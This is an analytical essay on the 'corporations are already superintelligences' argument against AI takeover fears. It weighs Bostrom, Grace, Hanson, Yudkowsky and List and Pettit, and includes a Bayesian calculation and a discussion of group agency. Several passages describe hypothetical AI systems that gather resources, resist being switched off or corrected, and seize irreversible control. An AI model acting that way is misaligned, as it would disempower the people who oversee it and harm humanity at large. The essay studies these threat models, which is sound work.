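# The argument that corporations are already superintelligences and have not taken over

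## What takeover and superintelligence mean, and who compared companies to them

The corporation argument is a reply to the fear that artificial intelligence will one day take control of the world from humans. Its proponents say that large companies and states already pursue goals that differ from humanity's and do things no single person could do, such as designing an airliner or delivering post across a continent. Since no company or state has taken over the world, they conclude that AI systems more capable than any person need not do so either.

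People who compare companies with AI draw very different lessons and often mean different things by "takeover" and "superintelligence".

### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A takeover here means that one agent, or a group acting together, gains control over humanity's future that the rest cannot reverse. Irreversibility is the most important condition. A company that buys control of a legislature, or an empire that rules half a continent for a century, does not meet it, because a later election, revolt or war can undo what it did.

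The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position from which an agent could carry out a takeover. He means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the agent's surroundings. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack, while a destroyer needs to succeed only once. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the attempt would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. The failure of every company and state to dominate the world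 is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because it does not show how close any of them came to ruining it.

An actor can also have the advantage and not use it. *Superintelligent takeover*, in Dialogue Review, gives the example of the United States at the start of the Cold War. A plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote his side on the Security Council, and four decades of fragile peace followed. Bostrom thinks many of the things that keep people from exploiting such a lead would not restrain an artificial system. Most people, for instance, would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might. If he is right, some past restraint came from human caution, which an AI may not share.

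The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover starts with developers building systems that can plan and act in the world better than people can. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals we would want, so its goals differ somewhat from ours. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so the system has a reason to gather them and to resist being switched off or corrected. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and it doesn't need to be malicious to do so. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI built to make paperclips turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory because people and their cities are in the way or are made of useful material.

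### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at nearly everything, from doing original science to getting on with others and showing good sense. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but don't qualify because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

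His second reason, that companies do worse than people in some fields, seems to me the better one. His definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, and he accepted that a group of networked computers could be one. If a network of machines can be an intellect, it is not obvious why a network of people can't be. But anyone can check that a company is worse than a clever person at conversation or quick decisions, which matters because his definition requires superiority in practically every field.

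Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise with page references. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is good at tasks that can be split into parts and done at the same time, and its designers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster than we are at the things we can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and other animals.

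Bostrom adds that each form could build the others, so all three could eventually do the same things. For example, a large group of ordinary minds might design a faster mind. In the short run, though, the three forms are good at different work, and that is when a contest with human rivals would take place.

Companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk, compares them with all three forms. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs divide into pieces that one person can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have discovered general relativity, though Einstein did.

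Bostrom does not count existing organisations even as collective superintelligences. He reserves that term for a system that would vastly outperform every present-day collective, and every other existing mind, across many very general domains. Any present human group would need very great enhancement to reach that level. He sets this threshold relative to the early twenty-first century and allows that, by Pleistocene standards, humanity today might already be approaching collective superintelligence.

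If something special happens once an AI passes a certain level of ability, one would expect something similar when an organisation passes it. A definition of superintelligence whose threshold depends on the date and the kind of system obscures that comparison. Organisations may well be superhuman if that means outperforming any one person at a wide range of tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats them that way, and lists markets and trivia teams among the ways groups pool what their members know. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, sets a much higher standard. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he has in mind a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". No company could meet that standard while there are people outside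 it.

Companies are already superhuman in the sense that they do many things better than any individual, but they are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The corporation argument needs only the weaker sense as its starting point. That may not be enough to support its conclusion, since the people who fear AI takeover mostly have the stronger sense in mind.

### From Hobbes to "slow AI"

People described organisations as artificial creatures long before computers existed. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than the natural men who made it for their protection, with sovereignty as its soul and magistrates as its joints. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that when an organisation uses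 people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever is used as a part in a machine is a part of the machine.

The comparison with AI in particular came later. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations fit the definition of an agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, also included governments, unions, churches and charities in the genus. His favourite evidence is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if the company and Jobs had been one agent.

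Kuipers thinks the risk of a takeover by intelligent machines is very small. He is more worried about corporations, which already exist. He argues that Darwinian competition gives the surviving firms a drive to survive, whereas a robot may or may not have one. In the dystopia he describes, humans are subjugated to corporations but, like chickens and dairy cows, do not face extinction. He does not think this future is inevitable.

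*The UFAI among us* also compared companies to AI, in a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, the forum's term for a system whose values are bad for people. The post told readers that they probably already belonged to an AI that uses humans as components, namely a corporation. It considered corporations not very good AIs because, like programs from the 1970s, they pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly. One objection in the comments has held up fairly well: people who call companies unfriendly superintelligences seldom say the same of governments and religions, which suggests that the charge comes partly from dislike of companies. The argument that corporations are superintelligences that have not taken over at least avoids that fault, because it relies on states as much as on firms.

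In 2013 the writer Tim Maly used the comparison to criticize corporations in a Quiet Babylon post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. It begins with a scenario in which people reward an AI for correct answers by pressing a button, and the AI eventually kills everyone to get presses faster. The AI's goal had been close to human welfare but not the same. Maly wondered whether the private pursuit of profit had likewise been closely aligned with improving people's lives for a long time, until firms found that they could reshape the planet to suit themselves. He admitted that he had put the thoughts together hastily and wanted to attach about a million caveats.

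Two science fiction writers brought the idea to a large audience in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, Ted Chiang (2017) started from a speech in which Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Musk's example elsewhere, according to the opening reproduced in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), was an AI given the harmless-looking job of picking strawberries. Chiang answered that we already have machines that lack insight and remorse, and "we just call them corporations". He thought the fear of AI reflected the people who held it, and wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

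Later that month Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, gave up on the singularity (the predicted moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding) as a way of explaining the world and turned to history instead. In the passage that Equitable Growth reprinted, he dates the development of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, meaning "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". "Slow AI" has been a common shorthand ever since.

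Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) soon replied sharply to Chiang. It compares his reasoning to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that the future will never contain fusion power. That conclusion would be absurd, all the more so because the resemblance is real. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that finding the "real" superintelligence means we can stop worrying about AI. It is a weaker answer to the corporation argument, which is that we have lived beside superhuman agents, in the form of companies, for centuries and are still in charge. Answering that argument requires showing that the track record of companies does not carry over to AI.

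Danny Hillis, a computer designer, argued in *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019) that nation states and corporations, as hybrids of people and information technology, are the first intelligent machines and have goals of their own. David Runciman, a political theorist, drew on Hobbes in *The Handover* (2023) to describe states and corporations as artificial agents to which people had been giving up decisions for some three hundred years before AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues used the comparison as a warning. They argued that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to run them, and that AI could end that need.

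### Three conclusions from one comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals we intend), noticed that people who accept the comparison draw different conclusions from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that companies are the real danger and that we should control them far more tightly or abolish them. A writer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued this in late 2017, claiming that corporations "have literally taken over the world" and that 69 of the hundred largest economies are companies. That figure measures size, and a firm larger than most countries can still lose a lawsuit in one of them.

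Others think that laws and markets keep companies more or less in check, and hope we can learn from this how to control AI. Miles addressed his video to this group. To keep the comparison clean, he assumed that the companies use no AI themselves, an assumption that gets less realistic every year.

The remaining conclusion, that AI will prove as harmless or as beneficial as companies have been, is the corporation argument this report examines. Miles mentioned it only in passing. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* gives an unusually cheerful version. It argues that corporations are sociopaths that have done great damage, but that they have also been a great force for good and mostly obey the law, so a world of companies run by superintelligent machines will be much like ours, with cheaper goods and more leisure. It makes an exception for governments, which write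 their own laws, and warns that a state headed by a superintelligence could go very badly. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, later made the argument more carefully by restating the usual case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems.

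## The argument step by step, and the forms a reply can take

Written out in full, the corporation argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Companies and states are agents: they have goals and act to reach them.
2. They are superhuman, in the sense that they do many things no individual can do.
3. Their goals differ from humanity's.
4. None of them has taken over the world.
5. AI systems would resemble them in the respects that matter.

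Conclusion: superhuman AI need not take over the world either.

According to premises 1 to 3, companies and states are the kind of agent that people fear AI will be, capable and with goals that differ from ours. If any of the three is false, the good behaviour of companies is not evidence about such agents. Premise 4 is the observation, and premise 5 applies it to AI. Most of the dispute is about premise 5.

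Premise 3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it requires a company's goals to differ from ours so much that we would expect a takeover. If companies leave us in charge only because they want much the same things as their customers and staff, then the lesson for AI is that it will be safe if it wants those things too, and people are already worried that it might not.

The conclusion that an AI takeover "need not" happen is also weak. Few people who fear one think it is inevitable, so showing that it is avoidable would change few minds. In the version worth arguing about, the conclusion is that an AI takeover is unlikely because corporations have not taken over.

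### Grace's parallel

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins with the usual case for catastrophe, which has three steps. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of extinction or something comparably final.) First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and training may produce them by accident. Second, the outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe. Third, if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They may destroy humanity quickly, or they may gain control gradually, as power and resources flow to whatever is more intelligent.

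Near the end of the essay, Grace repeats the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Very little has to change, and her original example of a goal that is useful for a time but eventually deadly was already "maximize company revenue". Companies are goal-directed because that is profitable, we have no way to make them pursue human welfare itself, and a large firm can gather resources more easily than a person can. By the same three steps, a world with powerful corporations should be heading for disaster. Grace grants that there are real problems with corporations of the kind the argument describes, but people do not generally think those problems will kill everyone, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

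She admits that a couple of pieces do not carry over to companies but says that they don't seem integral. Both are claims about machine learning. The first is that training may produce goal-directed systems nobody intended, which makes no difference here because companies are plainly goal-directed already. The second may matter more. It is that training tends to leave a system with goals other than the intended ones, and that goals that go astray at random are probably deadly. A company's goals can drift from those of its founders, but they remain things that people want. Someone who thinks AI goals could be far stranger than that could cite this as a relevant difference between companies and AI systems.

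Grace expects the reply that corporations do not destroy the world because they consist of humans and so can be "somewhat reined in", or because they are not smart enough or not coherent enough. She answers that "the original argument needs to make reference to these things" if it is to apply to AI and not to companies. This demand is the most useful part of her argument. People can still point to a difference between AI and companies, but they have to add it to the case against AI as a premise and defend it.

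Naming a difference between companies and AI systems commits the reply to further claims. If the difference is that companies have human members, the case for catastrophe needs a reason to expect that AI systems will be able to act without people who might refuse. If the difference is that companies are not smart enough, the case needs to specify a higher level of ability and argue that AI will reach it, because Grace defines superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and companies already pass that mark at many tasks. She also doubts that individual cleverness is the right measure. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician.

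Coherence, the third candidate, means pursuing one consistent set of goals across all one's choices. If companies are safe because they are incoherent, someone has to show that AI systems will be more coherent. Grace argues earlier in the essay that commercial pressure works both for and against coherence, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. Each repair therefore depends on a claim that she disputes separately.

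Grace concludes her essay by saying that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Benthall and Hanson

Sebastian Benthall had made much the same substitution ten years earlier, in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. He started from the argument that a sufficiently clever machine would improve itself, gather resources and become disastrous unless it was friendly. He then applied it to organisations, meaning groups of people together with their information technology. Organisations have goals, he wrote, and many work to increase their cognitive powers by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.

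Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had told Benthall that organisations do not count as superhuman agents, which must be at least as good as people at just about every skill, including composing music and manipulating others. He added that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that an agent's intelligence should be judged only by the skills its goals require, so it does not matter that an oil company is bad at composing music. He also said that many organisations already have warehouses of computers.

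Benthall's rule about skills is sensible, but it weakens his argument. The relevant skills are those a takeover would require, such as strategy, persuasion and the invention of weapons, and a firm can excel at drilling for oil without being much better at any of these than its best employee. One reader commented on the post that organisations are very unlike potential AIs and suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another replied that they "rule the world anyway."

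Despite its title, Benthall's post concludes that if organisations are already superhuman and self-improving, we should be concerned about any whose motives are sufficiently unlike ours. Grace rejects this conclusion.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues instead from how organisations have behaved so far. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, an August 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he observed that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet remain largely under control in the ways that matter. None has destroyed the world, small organisations survive beside large ones, and outsiders can influence the large ones through elections, boards of directors and voting shares. He says we control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each action in advance or knowing their motives in detail.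 People harmed by a rogue firm can sue it or stop dealing with it, and politicians can combine against it. He asks why these methods should stop working when organisations have AI inside them.

By 2023 Hanson was using the word itself, though in quotation marks. His Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* describes companies, non-profits and governments as "superintelligent" organisations whose abilities far exceed those of individuals. It treats them as a safeguard as well as a precedent, since they supply most AI systems and closely test and monitor those systems because they are liable for the damage. A reader could doubt that companies are a good model of AI and still agree with Hanson that they have a strong motive to monitor AI systems.

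Hanson also says his argument would fail if there were a local intelligence explosion, which he calls "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds an improvement to its AI that helps it to find further improvements. Within hours to months, the system becomes better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or at innovating. Law, competition, norms and politics might not be able to restrain such a system. He thinks foom is unlikely, and stresses that to expect it, one has to believe that one small group will outrun everybody else, including all the other groups with similar machines. Believing that machines will one day be far smarter than people, or that a world full of them will grow much faster than ours, is not enough.

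Hanson had tested that idea on companies long before. In a 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a firm called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should be more believable than UberTool.

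Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Hanson's opponent in the debate, replied by asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two times in history that a world takeover had succeeded, one of which was the rise of human brains. This is a fair objection to the claim that no takeover has ever happened, because a list of companies and states leaves out the best-known case of a more intelligent kind of creature gaining power over all the others. But the comparison is imperfect, because humans never acted together to subdue the other animals, and a takeover in the sense used here requires one agent or a group acting together.

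### What defeats a parallel, and what defeats a track record

Grace and Hanson both compare AI with companies, but their arguments fail in different ways. Grace's is a refutation by parallel. She applies the reasoning behind the argument for catastrophe to corporations, where its premises seem true and its conclusion seems false, and infers that the reasoning is flawed. If she is right, the argument for catastrophe, as stated, does not establish its conclusion, though a better argument for the same conclusion might still exist.

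A defender of the case can reply in three ways. They can deny that one of its premises holds for companies. They can add a premise that is true of AI and false of companies, which is what Grace asks for. Or they can accept the conclusion and say that companies are taking over, only slowly. Benthall leans towards the third reply, and the writer for Common Dreams embraced it. Logically, a single difference between AI and companies is enough to answer the argument, as long as it affects the outcome and is actually true of AI.

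Hanson argues by induction that because superhuman agents have been around for centuries and none has taken over, the next kind probably won't either. This argument can hold even if the case for catastrophe contains no mistake. Each plausible difference between AI and companies weakens it without refuting it outright. So does any reason to think that no takeover would have happened by now anyway, for example because no organisation had yet acquired the means.

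The burden of proof also differs between the two arguments. Someone who fears AI has to answer Grace's parallel by supplying the missing premise, while someone reassured by the track record has to show that AI belongs in the same class as companies. People can easily confuse the two and treat a gap in an argument for danger as evidence of safety.

### How much a clean record is worth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the induction depends on premise 5. Suppose you start out thinking it 50% likely that superhuman agents with divergent goals, of the sort AI might become, usually take over. You then find no takeover in the history of companies and states. Suppose that history had only a 5% chance of happening if such agents usually take over and organisations are relevantly like AI, and was otherwise certain. You can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising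 a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how far to change your estimate.

Suppose you start with even odds on the takeover theory and are 90% confident that organisations are relevantly like AI. If the theory is true, the chance that no company or state would have taken over by now is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. If the theory is false, the chance is 1. This record therefore lowers the probability of the theory from 50% to 0.145 / (0.145 + 1), or about 13%. If you are only 10% confident in the resemblance, the chance of the record under the theory is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.905, and the probability of the theory falls only to 0.905 / 1.905, or about 48%.

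The table below adds some other values. The right-hand column is for someone who thinks the record of no takeover had a 50% chance of occurring even if the takeover theory is true and organisations are like AI, perhaps because takeovers take longer than a few centuries.

| Confidence that organisations are relevantly like AI | Probability of the takeover theory, if the record had a 5% chance | The same, if the record had a 50% chance |
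|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 13% | 35% |
| 50% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 48% | 49% |

If we are 90% confident that organisations resemble AI, more history makes little difference. Even if the record were impossible under the theory, the theory's probability would fall only from 13% to about 9%, because there would still be a chance that organisations were never a good model of AI. Evidence about how AI systems differ from companies could remove that chance, but more years of companies behaving well could not.

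The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who begins 90% sure of the takeover theory, and is just as confident of the resemblance, ends up at about 57%, and so still thinks that takeover is more likely than not.

Some reasons to doubt the resemblance do not depend on particular abilities. AI Impacts points out that humans have no division between software and hardware, so barriers that contain people may not contain a digital mind. Designers also cannot separate a person's mind into modules, which limits what they can build out of people, and they may program AI to work very differently from a brain. None of this shows that AI would be more dangerous than a company, but it does make 90% look high for someone who has not examined the differences.

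### Two general replies

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied to Grace later in 2022 that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company employs a small share of the world's people, and those people only partly agree with one another and lose a lot of effort to coordination. Jenner and Treutlein still thought economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than AI.

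They also rebuilt the case for catastrophe. Grace's version relied on a system somewhat more capable than the best human, and they agreed that such a system might not be very dangerous. In their version, people keep building more capable systems until some are able to disempower humanity. People will do so because they want hard things done, such as preventing all diseases, and because competition keeps making the tasks harder. For example, it is harder to win an election with an AI that places advertisements when the opponent has the same AI. At some point, they argue, the objectives people give to machines will be more difficult than disempowering humanity.

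This gives Grace the kind of premise she asked for, one that is meant to be true of AI and false of companies, namely that its power will keep growing until it exceeds the combined strength of humanity. But that premise is a forecast, and the level AI has to reach may rise. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace illustrated this with soldiers. In the sixteenth century, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a far smaller modern force could probably have done the same, yet no single modern soldier can seize even a small city today, because everyone else has better weapons too. If people use AI to guard against AI, the threshold rises as the systems improve. The reply also fits companies better than states, some of which govern more than a billion people. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, another response to Grace, argues that anyone who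 draws lessons from the record of companies should consider governments as well. Jenner and Treutlein's reply also gives no reason to expect a takeover while AI systems are about as capable as a large firm, so Grace's parallel still holds for that period.

Yudkowsky replies in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which he contributed heavily. He wants to avoid the continuum fallacy, the mistake of thinking that things that differ only by degree do not really differ. So he takes a standard list of the abilities that make an agent advanced and asks whether companies have each one in full. They have some because their members do, such as general intelligence, an understanding of the wider world and the ability to deceive people. They lack others, or have them only for work that can be split among many people. He then asks whether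 companies pursue their interests as single-mindedly as the theory of AI takeover supposes. He also considers what surrounds them, including other firms of the same size, governments, public opinion and trading partners, all driven by people who think at the same speed. He ends with a list of ways in which a paperclip maximizer, the machine in Bostrom's example, might differ from a company, such as thinking faster and having copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

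Yudkowsky then names the mistakes he sees in the comparison. Calling corporations superintelligences can be a case of the noncentral fallacy, in which a speaker puts an atypical thing in a category so that listeners will assume it has the typical features. It can also be what he calls reference class tennis, where each side picks whichever comparison suits it and neither can win. He calls the inference that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations "precedented therefore harmless". AI Impacts has since listed the objection that an argument for AI risk also seems to apply to corporations, and a reader replied with only a link to Yudkowsky's page.

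The charge is fair against some uses of the corporation argument, because a precedent for a mild version of something doesn't prove that a stronger version will be mild. It doesn't apply to the graded form of the argument, in which the precedent lowers a probability by an amount that depends on how closely the two cases resemble each other. Yudkowsky allows for this form, since he calls the comparison fallacious only "to the extent one credits the dissimilarities" as relevant to the question.

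His list is also a less complete answer to Grace than to Hanson. Many of the entries describe what a machine could "potentially" do, or depend on how much a mind gains by investing in its own improvement, which nobody knows. They could serve as the premise she asked for, but each still has to be argued for. Another entry describes a paperclip maximizer as motivated to kill all opposition, including all humans. Grace could fairly reject that one, because the case for catastrophe still has to establish that AI systems will have such goals. Adding the other entries as premises would also narrow the case from all superhuman systems with divergent goals to those that think much faster than people, copy themselves freely or improve their own design.

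## Whether companies and states are agents with goals of their own

The statement that Microsoft intends to raise its profits is naturally read as shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. If such statements are never more than shorthand, premise 1 of the corporation argument is false, because the only agents involved are ordinary people. Nobody expected ordinary people to take over the world individually. The best-known case for the opposite view comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that some organisations are group agents, which form beliefs and goals and act on them in a way that does not reduce to any one member.

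### What an organisation must do to count as an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and can act on its surroundings to reach those goals based on those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A company also seems to meet them if its forecasts show falling demand, its board has set a sales target and its staff cut prices to reach that target.

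List adds an argument for taking such descriptions literally. Economists model a firm as a rational agent seeking profit, and scholars of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. If we cannot make sense of what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to share a street, or workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

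### Three directors and one product

An organisation could meet these conditions and still never hold a view that its members did not. The discursive dilemma shows how an organisation's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product, and all agree that the company should launch it only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
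|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board's majority decisions are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. The board votes two to one that the product is safe, two to one that it is profitable, and two to one against launching it.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, presents the discursive dilemma as a general form of the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. In such a court, each element of a claim can have majority support even though a majority would reject the claim itself. Pettit argues that any group that professes purposes will run into the dilemma and has to impose the discipline of reason on the group as a whole. For example, a company whose board told a regulator in March that a product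 was safe and a bank in April that it would make money will have trouble explaining in May why it dropped the product.

The board can avoid the contradiction by voting on two of the questions and letting those votes settle the third. If the directors vote on safety and profit, the company launches, although two of the three oppose it. If they vote on safety and the launch, the company does not launch, and its official view has to be that the product would lose money, which only B believes. If they vote on profit and the launch, the official view is that the product is unsafe, which only C believes. The company's position therefore depends on which questions the board votes on, even though the directors' opinions stay the same. Each position includes an answer that most of the directors reject, but the company's staff will still act on it, and in this sense the view belongs to the organisation.

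A board that votes condition by condition can even launch a product that every director opposes. If the product must be legal as well as safe and profitable, and A doubts only its safety, B only its profitability and C only its legality, each condition passes by two votes to one. List cites formal results, some of them from his own work with Pettit, which suggest that the problem is general. A group that wants consistent answers to connected questions usually cannot take each answer from its members' views on that question alone.

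The directors in these examples share a goal, though, and disagree about facts. The dilemma explains how a company can reach judgements of its own, but it is much weaker evidence that a company has goals of its own, which premise 3 requires.

### Apple and Steve Jobs

Kuipers's favourite evidence, the removal of Steve Jobs from Apple, bears more directly on goals. Kuipers calls it a firing, but Jobs lost his operating role in 1985 after the board backed the chief executive, John Sculley, and resigned some months later. Kuipers accepts that one could describe the episode as a political struggle among senior managers, but answers that such a struggle is how a company makes a decision, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. He argues that a chief executive keeps the job only while his actions look consistent with the company's goals, and that the checks inside a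 large company usually stop even a founder from changing its priorities much. He adds that independence is a matter of degree, since a tiny company's agency is indistinguishable from its founders'.

The episode doesn't show that Apple was more than the people who outvoted Jobs, since any committee can remove its chairman. Jobs also came back in 1997 and remade the company's products, which counts against the claim that a large company's structure protects its priorities from powerful individuals. Better evidence that a company has its own goals would be a goal that stayed the same after everyone who held it had left. Many old companies have kept pursuing profit through several complete changes of staff, but that may only mean that the new owners and managers wanted money too.

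### Whether the agent is a fiction

Some philosophers think List and Pettit have mistaken a convenient way of talking for a fact. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Lars Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is just a fiction. Elsewhere he disputes the claim on which List's argument rests, that treating groups as agents helps us predict and explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit underestimate how much members act strategically towards one another. He does not deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible.

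Suppose the three directors vote on safety and profit and let the decision follow. Honest votes lead to a launch, which B does not want. So B, who believes the product is safe, votes that it is unsafe. Now only A has voted that it is safe, so the board declares it unsafe and cancels the launch. C could get the same result by voting that the product is unprofitable. The company's official beliefs would be a poor basis for predicting its behaviour, because they came out of this manoeuvring. It would be better to find out what B and C wanted and whether either had foreseen what honest votes would lead to.

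List's paper gives a partial answer. He writes that disagreements and power struggles among members do not count against a group's agency, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. Whether a group meets this condition depends on the case. You can predict that an airline will try to raise fares when fuel prices rise without knowing who runs it, but to predict what a divided board will do, you need to know who is on it. This mixed result is compatible with the corporation argument, which needs companies to behave like goal-directed agents over a wide range of situations but doesn't need them to literally be agents.

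### An AI whose parts are people

In his 2021 paper, List compares group agents with AI systems. He suggests that agency can run on different kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in organisations. On this view, a company is a special case of an AI system. Both combine information from many sources and have to revise their beliefs when new information comes in, and both need to be reasonably consistent as a whole to function well.

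List also notes that a company cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas a running AI system may need little or no human input. People make up a company, but they only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist but do not make its adult decisions. List makes this comparison to work out who is responsible when a company or a machine does harm, but it also affects premise 3. However surprising a company's position is, it results from its members' present attitudes and the procedure that combines them. Even when every director opposed the launch, each step towards it had the support of two of the three directors. An AI system's goals have no similar connection to anyone's current attitudes. Its developers influenced those goals during training, and may have done so badly.

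### Whether firms maximise profit

People who compare companies with a badly designed AI usually assume that a company's goal is to maximise shareholder value, and often add that the law demands it. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, in which the Michigan Supreme Court held in 1919 that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court likewise found that the directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had failed in their duty to eBay, a shareholder, by protecting the company's culture at the expense of share value.

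Kuipers reviewed these and other American cases in 2012 and concluded that the duty is looser than people think. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors act in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise. In the *Unocal* case of 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed directors fighting a hostile bid to weigh the effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, it held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, the directors must get the best price for shareholders. The strict duty therefore applies only then. Otherwise, directors may consider other people's interests if they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders, which is easy to do. Kuipers thinks a large company with farmland or property in coastal cities could defend substantial spending on climate change this way.

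Companies do not maximise shareholder value, either. The Arbital page on corporations observes that the people inside one do not all work toward the same goal, and that an executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal liability. In its example, a company successfully assassinates a rival's chief executive. The company would benefit, but the people who arranged the killing would bear most of the legal risk without getting all of the reward. Executives are also sometimes lazy in the face of competition, and there are limits to what employees will do to keep their employer in business.

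Shareholders do not always get what they want, even from a company that is trying hard to make money. Kuipers points out that shareholders would threaten the company's existence if they all cashed in their shares, so the company has an interest in persuading them to stay invested. This interest is about the best candidate for a goal that belongs to the company itself. But growth and survival are fairly ordinary goals, and companies pursue them unevenly.

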